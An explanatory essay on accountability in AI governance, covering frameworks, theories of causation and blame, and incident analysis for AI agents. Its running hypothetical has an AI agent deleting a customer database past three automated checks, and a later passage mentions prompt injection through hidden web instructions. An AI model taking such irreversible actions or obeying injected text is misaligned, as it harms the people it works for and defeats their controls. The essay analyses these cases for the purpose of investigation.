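# Accountability in trustworthy AI and what the analysis of failures can establish

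## What accountability means and why frameworks for trustworthy AI require it

Accountability, in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), is the requirement that particular people and organisations answer for what an AI system does. It is a standard requirement in frameworks for trustworthy AI, meaning AI that meets published conditions, such as safety, fairness and transparency, that would justify trusting it. Part of this work happens before an event (ex-ante), when developers test a system and document how they built it. Much of it happens afterwards (ex-post), when something has gone wrong and somebody has to establish what happened, why, and whose decisions contributed. Courts, regulators and company boards then depend heavily on what investigators can find out.

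For example, a bank might use software to rate how likely loan applicants are to repay. If the developers trained it on lending records that reflect past discrimination, it may turn away a customer who would have repaid. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, use a case like this to show who is accountable to whom, and for what. The bank must answer to the customer for the rating algorithm; she can request an explanation, and the bank may have to revise its decision. The vendor that supplied the model answers to the bank, and the credit department answers to the bank's board. In the United States, the bank also faces government examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for these examiners (OCC, 2026) covers AI in credit decisions and has components on accountability, documentation and auditability.

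### The parts of an accountability relationship

The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces its history to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Now people in authority account to citizens instead. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given official or agency is subject to accountability at all. Writers on AI, including Novelli and colleagues, have built on his definition.

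Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as the bank, and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these conditions have to hold. A company that publishes a statement about a failure, when and how it chooses, has informed the public, but Bovens would not call that accountability if nobody in particular can question the company. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

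Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some would include only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens agrees with those who think the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being called to account from volunteering information, though he prefers the broader word "consequences". In many countries, ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still secure redress for people, and some forums reward good conduct. The consequences may also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then pressures the minister.

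People most often confuse accountability with transparency. Transparency makes information available, and Bovens regards it as an important precondition for accountability, but it does not oblige any specific forum to examine that information. The bank in the example could publish everything about its lending model without having to answer to anyone.

Responsibility can mean a duty to do something, such as a loan officer's duty to check a file, or having helped bring about an outcome. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, divides the second sense into causing a result and being morally culpable for it, and argues that a demand for answers should rest on at least one of the two. Accountability requires an outsider who asks for answers, whereas moral responsibility can remain private. Liability is narrower than either because it covers only legal responsibility for harm, usually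 a duty to pay compensation. A company can be liable but explain very little, for instance when it settles a claim out of court, and it can owe a regulator a full account of an event for which it never pays anyone.

### What the main frameworks require before and after a failure

The best-known European text is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel advising the European Commission. The group presented it after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. It calls AI trustworthy when it is lawful, ethical and robust, and breaks this down into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

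The group includes four things under accountability. The first is auditability, which means that internal or external auditors can assess the algorithms, the data and the design process. Second, organisations should identify, minimise and report negative impacts, and protect the people who raise them. Third, when two requirements conflict, the people who decide how to balance them should document the trade-off and remain answerable for it. Finally, people whom a system treats unjustly should have an accessible route to redress.

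*Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, holds "AI actors" accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the OECD's other AI principles, according to their roles and the context. AI actors are the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate these systems. The 2019 version contained only this requirement. The 2024 revision added two practical duties, which it moved from the principle on robustness and safety. The first is traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The second is systematic risk management at every phase of the system's life. The OECD's commentary distinguishes accountability from liability and responsibility, and adds that after a bad outcome, accountability implies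 action to secure a better one in future.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the third text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size. It is now revising the framework on instructions from the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025. The framework's recommendations are set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Before any failure, an organisation should document who is responsible for which risks, train those people, and have its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. It should also give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. When an incident occurs, the organisation should follow a documented process for tracking, response and recovery, and tell those affected.

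| Framework | Before a failure | After a failure | Who receives the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Auditable design, impact assessment, documented trade-offs | Reports of negative impacts, redress | Auditors and affected people |
| OECD | Traceable data, processes and decisions; risk management | Analysis of outputs, responses to inquiry, action to improve | Whoever makes the inquiry |
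| NIST | Documented roles, training, executive responsibility, channels for appeal | Incident response, recovery, notice to those affected | Management and affected communities |

The last column has the least detail because all three bodies spell out what the actor should do but mostly leave open the forum's powers, such as who may insist on an answer and what follows from a bad one. None of the texts is binding in itself. By Bovens's conditions, they do more to prepare an organisation to give an account than to oblige it to give one.

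More recent American guidance is similar but gives more detail on what should follow an incident. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. NIST is working the term into its communications after an executive order of 29 September 2026, as its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* explains. The guidance is for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. After an incident, such a company should collect, retain and analyse evidence, contain the agent before letting it resume, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The affected parties, the government and the public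 are all possible forums, but the practices are voluntary.

### Why accountability ranks as a core requirement

Accountability does not directly improve a system's performance, so including it beside safety and fairness in a framework for trustworthy AI needs to be justified. Writers on the subject have offered several arguments for including it, some stronger than others.

The most general reason frameworks require accountability is that their other requirements have no effect unless somebody must meet them. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) examines how governments and other bodies use words like transparency and explainability, and finds them mostly aspirational. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of principles, tells developers to respect people's autonomy, but its drafters neither defined autonomy nor provided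 any means of enforcement. Williams and colleagues conclude that such principles can hardly take effect until someone can be held accountable for breaching them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the American framework, similarly treats accountability, paired with transparency, as a characteristic that relates to all the others.

This shows only that rules need enforcement, and calling people to account is one way to enforce them. Bridge designers rely mainly on ex-ante verification: they fix the load the bridge must carry and verify the design before construction. Kroll, who uses bridges as an example, thinks this approach fails where rules are complex, contested or open to interpretation, and those are the areas where AI is most attractive. It also fails where developers leave the system to extract the rule from data, because then nobody has written down a rule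 to check. In these cases, someone has to examine the conduct afterwards and judge whether it was acceptable. This argument is persuasive for lending or policing, but ex-ante verification may provide most of the enforcement needed for a component with a complete, testable specification.

A second argument starts from delegation. The bank lets software decide what a loan officer used to decide, and Novelli and colleagues see accountability as a check on any such transfer. Whoever exercises power on another's behalf has to let that party monitor and judge the results, or the power becomes arbitrary. This argument fits a public agency, which holds its powers from citizens, and a vendor working for a bank, but it fits the refused applicant poorly because she delegated nothing. Her claim rests on the power the bank has over her, or on a legal right. Bovens had already observed that courts and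 professional associations call people to account without having delegated anything to them, so accountability doesn't require delegation.

Opacity is the reason most specific to AI. Novelli and colleagues list possible causes of a discriminatory result: biased training data, a bug, a programmer's error, misuse, the replication of discrimination in society at large, or some combination. If nobody can see inside the system, each participant can blame the others. Opacity also hinders the remedy, because accountability, in NIST's view, presupposes transparency. How serious this is depends on what the forum wants to know. It may be very hard to find out why a large neural network gave an applicant a particular score, but a written record can show who chose the training data, which tests the bank ran and who approved the release. NIST includes such decisions in the scope of transparency. Disclosing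 source code may be less useful, since it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, according to earlier work by Kroll and colleagues that Williams and colleagues cite.

Another reason for accountability is that wrong decisions need correcting and the people they harm may need compensation, so someone has to receive complaints and have the power to act on them. This supports redress more directly than accountability, and one can exist without the other. An insurance scheme could pay people whom AI systems harm without asking anybody to justify anything, and a regulator's fine may do nothing for the person who lost a loan. Williams and colleagues add that people may take more care if they expect to have to answer for what they do. They word this as a possibility, which seems right for an argument not backed by measurements.

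### Many hands

The oldest objection is that when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, argued this about government officials in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), since teams build software out of parts that other teams wrote. She also listed three other barriers: a habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and software companies that claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

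Kroll illustrates the problem with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency lost in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, the standby copy of a subroutine crashed while converting a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The active copy was running the same computation and crashed almost immediately afterwards. Bad data then reached the guidance software, which swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket veered, its boosters tore away, and it destroyed itself. The subroutine served no purpose after lift-off, but engineers had left it running in case of a brief launch delay. Direct losses came to about $370 million.

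An inquiry board reconstructed this chain in detail, yet no individual or team bore direct responsibility. Many of the programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers could have exposed the fault, but none did because each group kept to its own view of the project. Even a thorough causal account, then, may not identify anyone to blame.

Kroll thinks someone can still be accountable. The space agency was certainly responsible for the loss, and it could blame the whole development organisation in a way that changed engineering practice. Courts similarly deal with a corporation as a whole and leave it to divide responsibility among individuals internally. An organisation can also decide in advance that particular leaders answer for failures across their teams, which is close to NIST's recommendation that executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.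 But naming an individual risks blaming the wrong person. Kroll notes that people often attribute accidents with autonomous systems to "human error", even where the human had little meaningful control.

The organisational answer works best when all the actors belong to one organisation. Current AI systems often involve several. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a third deploys the product, and users give it instructions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia, and lists clarifying responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as work still to do. There can also be too many forums. Novelli and colleagues warn of "many eyes", where many overseers have different expectations. This leads to duplicated procedures, whereas having many actors leads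 to gaps.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised a more radical objection in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour because they know what it will do and can control it. A machine that keeps learning in use can acquire behaviour that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame them for it and that there is nobody else to blame. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

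Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons because just conduct in war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths. If such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, in his view it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned of its limits and could not foresee its choices, or the commander, who did not control its choice of target. Punishing the machine would make no sense.

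Critics deny that learning machines create such a gap on their own. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on the technology itself. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that people's ways of holding one another responsible are more varied and flexible than proponents of the gap assume. A developer who cannot predict what a system will do also usually knows this, and can still be asked why they released it, how they tested it and what means they had of stopping it.

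That reply does not fully answer Matthias's point, because blaming the developers would seem unfair if they took every reasonable precaution and the system still did something no one could have foreseen. But even if they are not morally to blame, they can still be accountable in Bovens's sense. The forum can demand an explanation, judge whether the precautions were in fact reasonable, and impose consequences accordingly. Novelli and colleagues also note that one can be accountable without being morally responsible, as under strict liability, which is legal liability that does not depend on fault. For behaviour that no one's input explains, they mention shared liability and insurance as ways to distribute the cost.

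### The charge of vagueness

A different complaint is that "accountability" has too many meanings to be enforceable. Scholars of public administration have made this complaint about their own field. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin observed that virtually every author produces a new definition, and Lindberg counted well over 100 subtypes and usages. Lindberg also criticized the vocabulary of actors and forums, which he thought restated an old idea in new terms and blurred the line between accountability and other limits on power.

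The meaning of "accountability" is also unclear in AI policy. The European expert group's glossary gives the word several dimensions. People must be able to explain their reasons, but the word may also express an ethical standard that falls short of legal consequences. An organisation that reads it in a guideline therefore can't tell from the word alone whether the demand is legally binding. According to Novelli and colleagues, the draft of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, didn't define the word. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 183 publications, describes the problem as understanding who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. This description leaves out the people who might question whoever is responsible.

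Novelli and colleagues identify seven features that any accountability arrangement has to specify: the context, the range of conduct it covers, the agent who answers for that conduct, the forum, the standard, the process and the implications. They also distinguish four goals: compliance, which binds the agent to a standard; reporting, which records the agent's conduct so that it can be explained; oversight, which involves examining the evidence; and enforcement, which determines the consequences the agent must bear. Policymakers tend to emphasise compliance and preliminary checks when they use accountability proactively, to prevent failures, and rely more on reporting and enforcement when they use it reactively, after an event.

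This analysis works well as a diagnostic. The OECD principle, for example, specifies the agent, the range and part of the process, but not the forum or the implications. Some of the missing elements can also be turned into things an auditor could check. In guidance that accompanies its framework, NIST suggests measuring whether designers, developers and deployers maintain clear lines of responsibility and are open to inquiries. But the analysis can't supply the missing elements. Novelli and colleagues found that the EU was converging on general values while its rules on oversight and enforcement remained largely undefined, which is more a political problem than a conceptual one. The charge of vagueness therefore applies to many texts that use the word "accountability", but much less to the idea itself.

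### An explanation, a lesson or a verdict

When a forum calls for an account after a failure, it may be asking for different things. Johan Olsen (2015), in a line that appears in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, grouped several of them: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and sanctioning what was inappropriate. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the process to show what went wrong, help prevent a repeat and identify who should answer for it. Separating these purposes helps because evidence that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

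An explanation describes how the failure came about. It can include causes that nobody could have changed and for which nobody was at fault, and people may want it for its own sake. A lesson identifies something worth changing so that the failure does not recur. It does not always require a full explanation, since engineers can switch off software that a rocket no longer needs without first working out each team's share in the loss. But a lesson is also a claim about future cases, so it needs support that an explanation does not. A verdict judges someone's conduct against a standard and attaches consequences. To reach one, a forum has to link the person or organisation to the failure and decide what they should have done. The Ariane board supplied an explanation and several lessons, but it spread responsibility so widely that no individual faced a verdict.

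The customer who was refused a loan could reasonably want an explanation, a lesson and a verdict from the bank. To explain the refusal, investigators would need the records of how the model scored her, and perhaps a way to test whether changing a detail in her file would have changed the result. To draw a lesson, they would need the scores of many other applicants, because they cannot tell from one refusal whether the fault is general. To reach a verdict, they would need to find out what the bank's staff knew when they approved the model, and which checks the law or the bank's own rules required of them.

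## The theory of causes and shares of responsibility

A verdict must link somebody's conduct to a failure, which requires a test of what counts as a cause. In *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) go further and call causation a prerequisite for accountability, so that an agent is accountable only for effects it caused. That seems too strong, since an examiner can question a bank about poor records before any customer is harmed, but it fits most inquiries into harm.

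An inquiry into a failure concerns one event. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) contrasts the general claim that texting at the wheel causes accidents with the claim that Alice caused a particular crash by texting. The claim about Alice is one of actual causation, which is harder to define than it looks.

A hypothetical case shows why. A company lets an AI agent tidy its cloud storage, and the agent issues a command to delete a customer database. Three automated checks inspect the command, and the system blocks a deletion only if at least two of them flag it. None flags the command, so the company loses the database.

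### The but-for test and the NESS test

Courts dealing with injuries most often use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The agent's command meets this test, because without it the database would still exist. The first check's miss does not, because a single flag would not have stopped the deletion. The same is true of the other two checks. Under this test, none of the three misses caused the loss individually, although together they allowed it.

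The test fails in this way whenever more has gone wrong than the outcome required. In the standard example, used throughout *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have started the fire. The forest would have burned without the match or without the lightning, so the test identifies no cause. It also fails when one cause pre-empts another. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle, but the test doesn't identify it as a cause because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

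Lawyers have a solution to the first problem, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described and Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, developed into the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. For the first check, one such set consists of the agent's command, the first miss and the second miss. This set is sufficient for the loss because only the third check remains, and one flag cannot block a deletion. Without the first miss, the set is no longer sufficient, since the first and third checks might both have flagged the command. The first miss is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other two.

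Halpern objects that nobody has said precisely what "sufficient" means here. Wright discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. But she dies whether or not that condition holds, so Halpern can't see how adding it makes the set any more sufficient. The list of conditions also has no obvious end. For example, Pamela must not be immune, and nobody must give her an antidote. In the storage case, the set would have to include that there was no backup and that nobody noticed in time to cancel the command.

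### Structural causal models

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, tried to remove this vagueness by making investigators write down how they think the event worked before they name any causes. In a structural causal model, variables describe what happened and equations describe how some variables depend on others. For the lost database, let A be 1 if the agent issues the command and 0 if it does not. Let F1, F2 and F3 be 1 if the corresponding check flags it, and let D be 1 if the database is lost. The main equation is then:

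D = 1 if A = 1 and F1 + F2 + F3 ≤ 1; otherwise D = 0.

"Exogenous" variables represent background conditions, such as the wording that made the command look harmless, and the investigator takes their values as given. All other variables are "endogenous", and only these can be causes. To find out what would have happened if the first check had flagged the command, the investigator sets F1 to 1, regardless of its equation, and recalculates the other endogenous variables.

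Halpern and Pearl published their definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The revised version has three conditions, which apply to the first check's miss (F1 = 0) as follows.

The first condition is that the supposed cause and the outcome both occurred, as they did here: F1 = 0 and D = 1.

The second condition is a but-for test under altered circumstances. The investigator may change some other variables and then see whether the outcome depends on the supposed cause. If the second check had flagged the command (F2 = 1), a flag from the first would have made two, enough to save the database, so the loss depends on the first miss under that change. As a safeguard, the outcome must still occur under the change when the supposed cause keeps its actual value, even if the investigator returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The example meets this requirement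 because with F1 = 0 and F2 = 1 there is only one flag and the database is still lost.

Finally, the cause must contain nothing unnecessary. The first check's miss combined with a power cut in another building would not qualify. A single variable like F1 meets this condition automatically, so the miss is a cause.

The safeguard prevents a pre-empted event from counting as a cause. Suppose a second agent sends the same command a minute later and finds nothing left to delete. If the first agent had not acted, the loss would have depended on the second. But the second command did not in fact remove anything. When the investigator holds that fact fixed and takes away the first command, the database survives, so the second command fails the test. This works only if the model has a variable for which command removed the data. Halpern compares it to a murder trial in which the side where the bullet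 entered shows who fired the fatal shot. In software, the equivalent evidence is usually a timestamp in a log.

Later counterexamples led to another revision. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows investigators to hold other variables at their actual values but not to change them. Under this rule, the first miss is no longer a cause by itself, because the other checks also missed, and with their misses held fixed, a flag from the first check would not change the outcome. Any two misses together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". The agent's command is a cause under every version. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that it is useful. The NESS test may be closer to this work than criticism of the test suggests. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008)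 restates the test's central idea in structural models and gives conditions under which the two approaches agree. All of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet those conditions.

### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions determine whether something was a cause, but not how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures this with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor alone. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter for the winner has degree 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each has degree 1.

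The agent's command is already decisive, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. For each missed check, one other check would have to change, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2. The degrees add up to 2.5, so they cannot be used directly to divide a bill for damages.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation (2021)* proposes shares that compare the participants in one model with each other. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group of the others. If a group counts as responsible when its members could together have prevented the loss, the agent's share is 1/2 and each of the three checks has a share of 1/6, for a total of 1.

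| | But-for test | NESS test | 2005 definition | 2015 definition | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's command | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each missed check | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The degree of responsibility depends heavily on what everyone else did. If the third check had flagged the command, the first and second misses would each have become decisive, and their degrees would have risen from 1/2 to 1, even though the team behind the first check would have done nothing differently. The degree also depends on the blocking rule. If a single flag were enough to stop a deletion, each miss would have degree 1, and if all three were necessary, each would have degree 1/3. This makes the measure useful to designers, who can lower the degree of every component by adding redundancy, as Chockler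 and Halpern point out. It is less suitable for judging how badly anybody behaved. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and discusses alternatives, such as halving the degree with each further change or giving some variables more weight.

### The probability of necessity

Sometimes investigators cannot reconstruct the event and have only statistics. Suppose an update to the agent raises the rate of harmful deletions from 1 to 3 per 1,000 runs, and a customer using the updated version loses data. The probability of necessity is the probability that this customer would not have suffered the loss without the update, given that the update was installed and the loss occurred. Under two assumptions, Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive it from the two rates:

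probability of necessity = (rate with the update − rate without it) / rate with the update

This gives (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Out of every three losses with the update, one would have happened anyway. If the update had raised the rate only to 1.5 per 1,000, the result would be 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. A civil court that asks whether causation is more likely than not needs a probability above 0.5, so a customer would succeed in the first case but not in the second. The probability passes 0.5 only when the update more than doubles the risk, and courts have often required a relative risk above 2. Some laws avoid the calculation by presuming causation in certain cases.

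The first assumption is that users with and without the update were otherwise alike. Suppose instead that customers with riskier tasks installed the update first, and that they would have had 2 losses per 1,000 even without it. The probability of necessity then falls from 0.67 to (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33, and the first customer loses.

The second assumption, called monotonicity, is that the update never prevented a loss that would otherwise have occurred. Software updates often violate this assumption because they fix some faults and introduce others. If the update removed every old cause of loss and added new ones at a rate of 1.5 per 1,000, then every loss under the new version was due to the update, even though the risk rose by only half. Without monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's formula gives only a minimum for the probability that the update caused the loss, which lies between 0.67 and 1 in the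 first case and between 0.33 and 1 in the second. The second customer therefore has not shown that the update more likely than not caused the loss, but the company has not shown the opposite.

AI agents raise a further difficulty because their outputs are usually partly random, so the same agent may delete a database in one run and leave it alone in the next. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study mechanisms that remain random even after all their causes are fixed. If there are no hidden causes, the probability of necessity as they define it is the chance that a run without the update goes well, which is 0.999 in both cases. An update that made no difference would get the same score, because a new run would almost always go well anyway. Before relying on such a figure, a court would have to decide whether "without the update" means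 the same run with the same random draws or a new run with new ones.

### What the mathematics leaves open

An investigator who applies these definitions correctly can still reach almost any conclusion by choosing a different model. The equation for the lost database has no variable for backups, so the lack of one cannot be a cause. If the investigator adds a variable for whether the company kept a backup from which it could have restored the data, the lack of a backup becomes a but-for cause with degree 1. Halpern gives the example of a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car accident. Most people blame the drinking, a road engineer blames the sharp curve, a politician blames the legal drinking age, and a psychologist blames a recent break-up. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition can accommodate all of these causes, because each may hold a lesson for somebody. But a verdict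 has a serious problem if a company draws up the model and leaves out its own decisions. Kacianka and colleagues warn that the modelling is "highly subjective and context sensitive".

Whether something counts as a cause depends on the values each variable can take, as well as on which variables are included. In one of Wright's cases, two defendants discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent into a river, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the second defendant is not a cause if the first could discharge only 15 units or none, but is a cause if the first could have discharged 4, because with only 4 units from the first, the injury would have depended on the second's 13.

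Investigators must also decide what counts as normal. If a hospital has 100 doctors and a patient goes untreated, each doctor's failure to act is a cause on a literal reading, though only one doctor was assigned to the case. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore consider only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened. It would have been normal for the assigned doctor to treat the patient, but not for the other 99. "Normal" can mean frequent, morally right or in line with a rule, and these can conflict. If the storage checks miss most commands of this type, a flag would have been unusual, so the misses stop counting as causes if "normal" means only "frequent". A company could then excuse a failure by showing that it happened often. Halpern concedes that a modeller can remove any unwanted cause by choosing a suitable ordering of what is normal. A published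 standard, such as the legally required strength of a seat belt, makes this harder.

Assigning blame also requires facts about what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose the team that loosened the first check believed there was a 90 per cent chance that the other two would both flag such a command, and a 10 per cent chance that both would miss it. Its degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. If the team should have known that all three checks relied on the same language model, which made it 80 per cent likely that the other two would also miss the command, its degree of blame is 0.4. Legal theories differ on whether to use what people knew beforehand, what they should have known, or what they knew afterwards. This choice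 can affect the degree of blame more than anything in the causal model, and internal emails and test reports may be the only evidence of what people knew.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, but accept that moral judgement needs both. Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner addressed this in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They compare how likely the person thought the bad outcome was under the chosen action and under an available alternative. They then discount the difference if the alternative would have been costly. A manager who could have had a person confirm every deletion at almost no expense is therefore more blameworthy than one whose only alternative was to shut down the service. The person judging blame decides how heavily to weigh the cost.

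### Engineering models of accidents

Engineers had ways to represent accidents before computer scientists formalised causation. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down through "and" and "or" gates to basic faults. In the database example, the database is lost if the agent issues the command and at least two of the three checks miss it. The smallest combinations of faults that produce the top event are called minimal cut sets, and here each contains the command and two misses. The NESS test uses the same sets.

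Analysts can also use fault trees to calculate the probability of a failure. If each of the three checks misses 10 per cent of dangerous commands and the misses are independent, at least two will miss the same command 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same model and always fail together, the figure is 10 per cent. The method is clear and well suited to hardware with known failure rates, but it covers only faults that somebody thought to include, and wrongly assuming that faults are independent can make a system look much safer than it is.

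James Reason, a British psychologist, shifted attention to the organisation. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he compared a system's layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator's slip. Others are latent conditions, such as poor design or understaffing, which may go unnoticed for years. Aviation investigators use a classification based on this model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) summarises its four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. In the storage case, investigators using Reason's model would look beyond the three misses to whoever decided that one team could loosen a check without telling the others.

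Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks models based on layers or chains of events are still too simple for software. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation imposes constraints on the level below and needs feedback on whether they work. Accidents result when the constraints are inadequate or nobody enforces them, even if no component breaks. For example, the agent may have followed its instructions and each check may have met its specification, but nobody had prohibited deleting a customer database without a person's approval. Leveson's approach handles failures of coordination better than a fault tree does. But it usually produces a long list of inadequate controls without assigning shares of responsibility, and the claim that a missing constraint would have prevented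 the accident is a but-for claim that needs evidence.

### The dispute over root causes

Many organisations require a "root cause analysis" after a failure, in which investigators often ask why repeatedly until they reach something fundamental. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents in medicine, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that it is fundamentally wrong to attribute a serious accident in a complex system to one root cause, because such systems have so many defences that only several faults together can cause one. Leveson adds that investigators choose where to stop, and often stop at an operator's mistake or at something they already know how to fix. Peerally and colleagues, in *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (2017), found that in health care the name encourages a search for a single cause and the resulting remedies are often weak.

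Defenders can reply that competent analysts look for several causes, and that every inquiry has to stop somewhere. The storage case suggests a narrower defence. If all three checks relied on one language model that could not recognise this type of command, replacing that model would have produced three flags and saved the database. The shared model is a but-for cause of all three misses, and it is reasonable to call it their root. It is not the root of the whole failure, because the agent also had to issue the command. It is also not a natural end point for the inquiry, since someone chose to use one model for all three checks, perhaps to save money. "Root cause" is a sound term for a common source of several faults, and for the point where an organisation has decided to intervene, but it misleads when it implies that the other causes mattered less.

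The dispute matters in practice because AI rules have adopted the term. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a root cause analysis of serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

### Sorting the causes of an AI agent's failure

Ezell and colleagues try to fill this gap for AI agents with their own framework. They adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, and divide possible causes into three groups.

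System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

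Contextual factors are specific to the occasion and consist of how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it. For example, an agent may have more access than it needs, or it may read a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions (prompt injection).

Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a poor course of action, or carry out a good one incorrectly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. These errors are closest to the harm, and they arise from system and contextual factors.

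In the storage case, the agent may have mistaken the customer database for test data, which would be an error of understanding. The user may have contributed by asking it to "clean up everything old", and the developer by giving it no instructions about live data. All three could be true at once, and each suggests a remedy by a different party. Ezell and colleagues treat the categories, which can overlap, as a source of hypotheses to test against records.

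| Record | Factors it helps to identify | What it could reveal about the lost database |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts and outside information | Contextual | Whether the request was vague or an attacker had altered it |
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, change logs | System | Whether the developer had restricted deletions, and whether an update removed the restriction |
| Tool permissions, state and errors | Contextual | Whether the agent needed access to live data, and what the storage service reported back |
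| Written reasoning, responses and actions | All three | Whether the agent identified the database correctly before deleting it |
| Exact version, settings, random seed, access to the model | All three, mainly through reruns | Whether the agent does it again under the same conditions |

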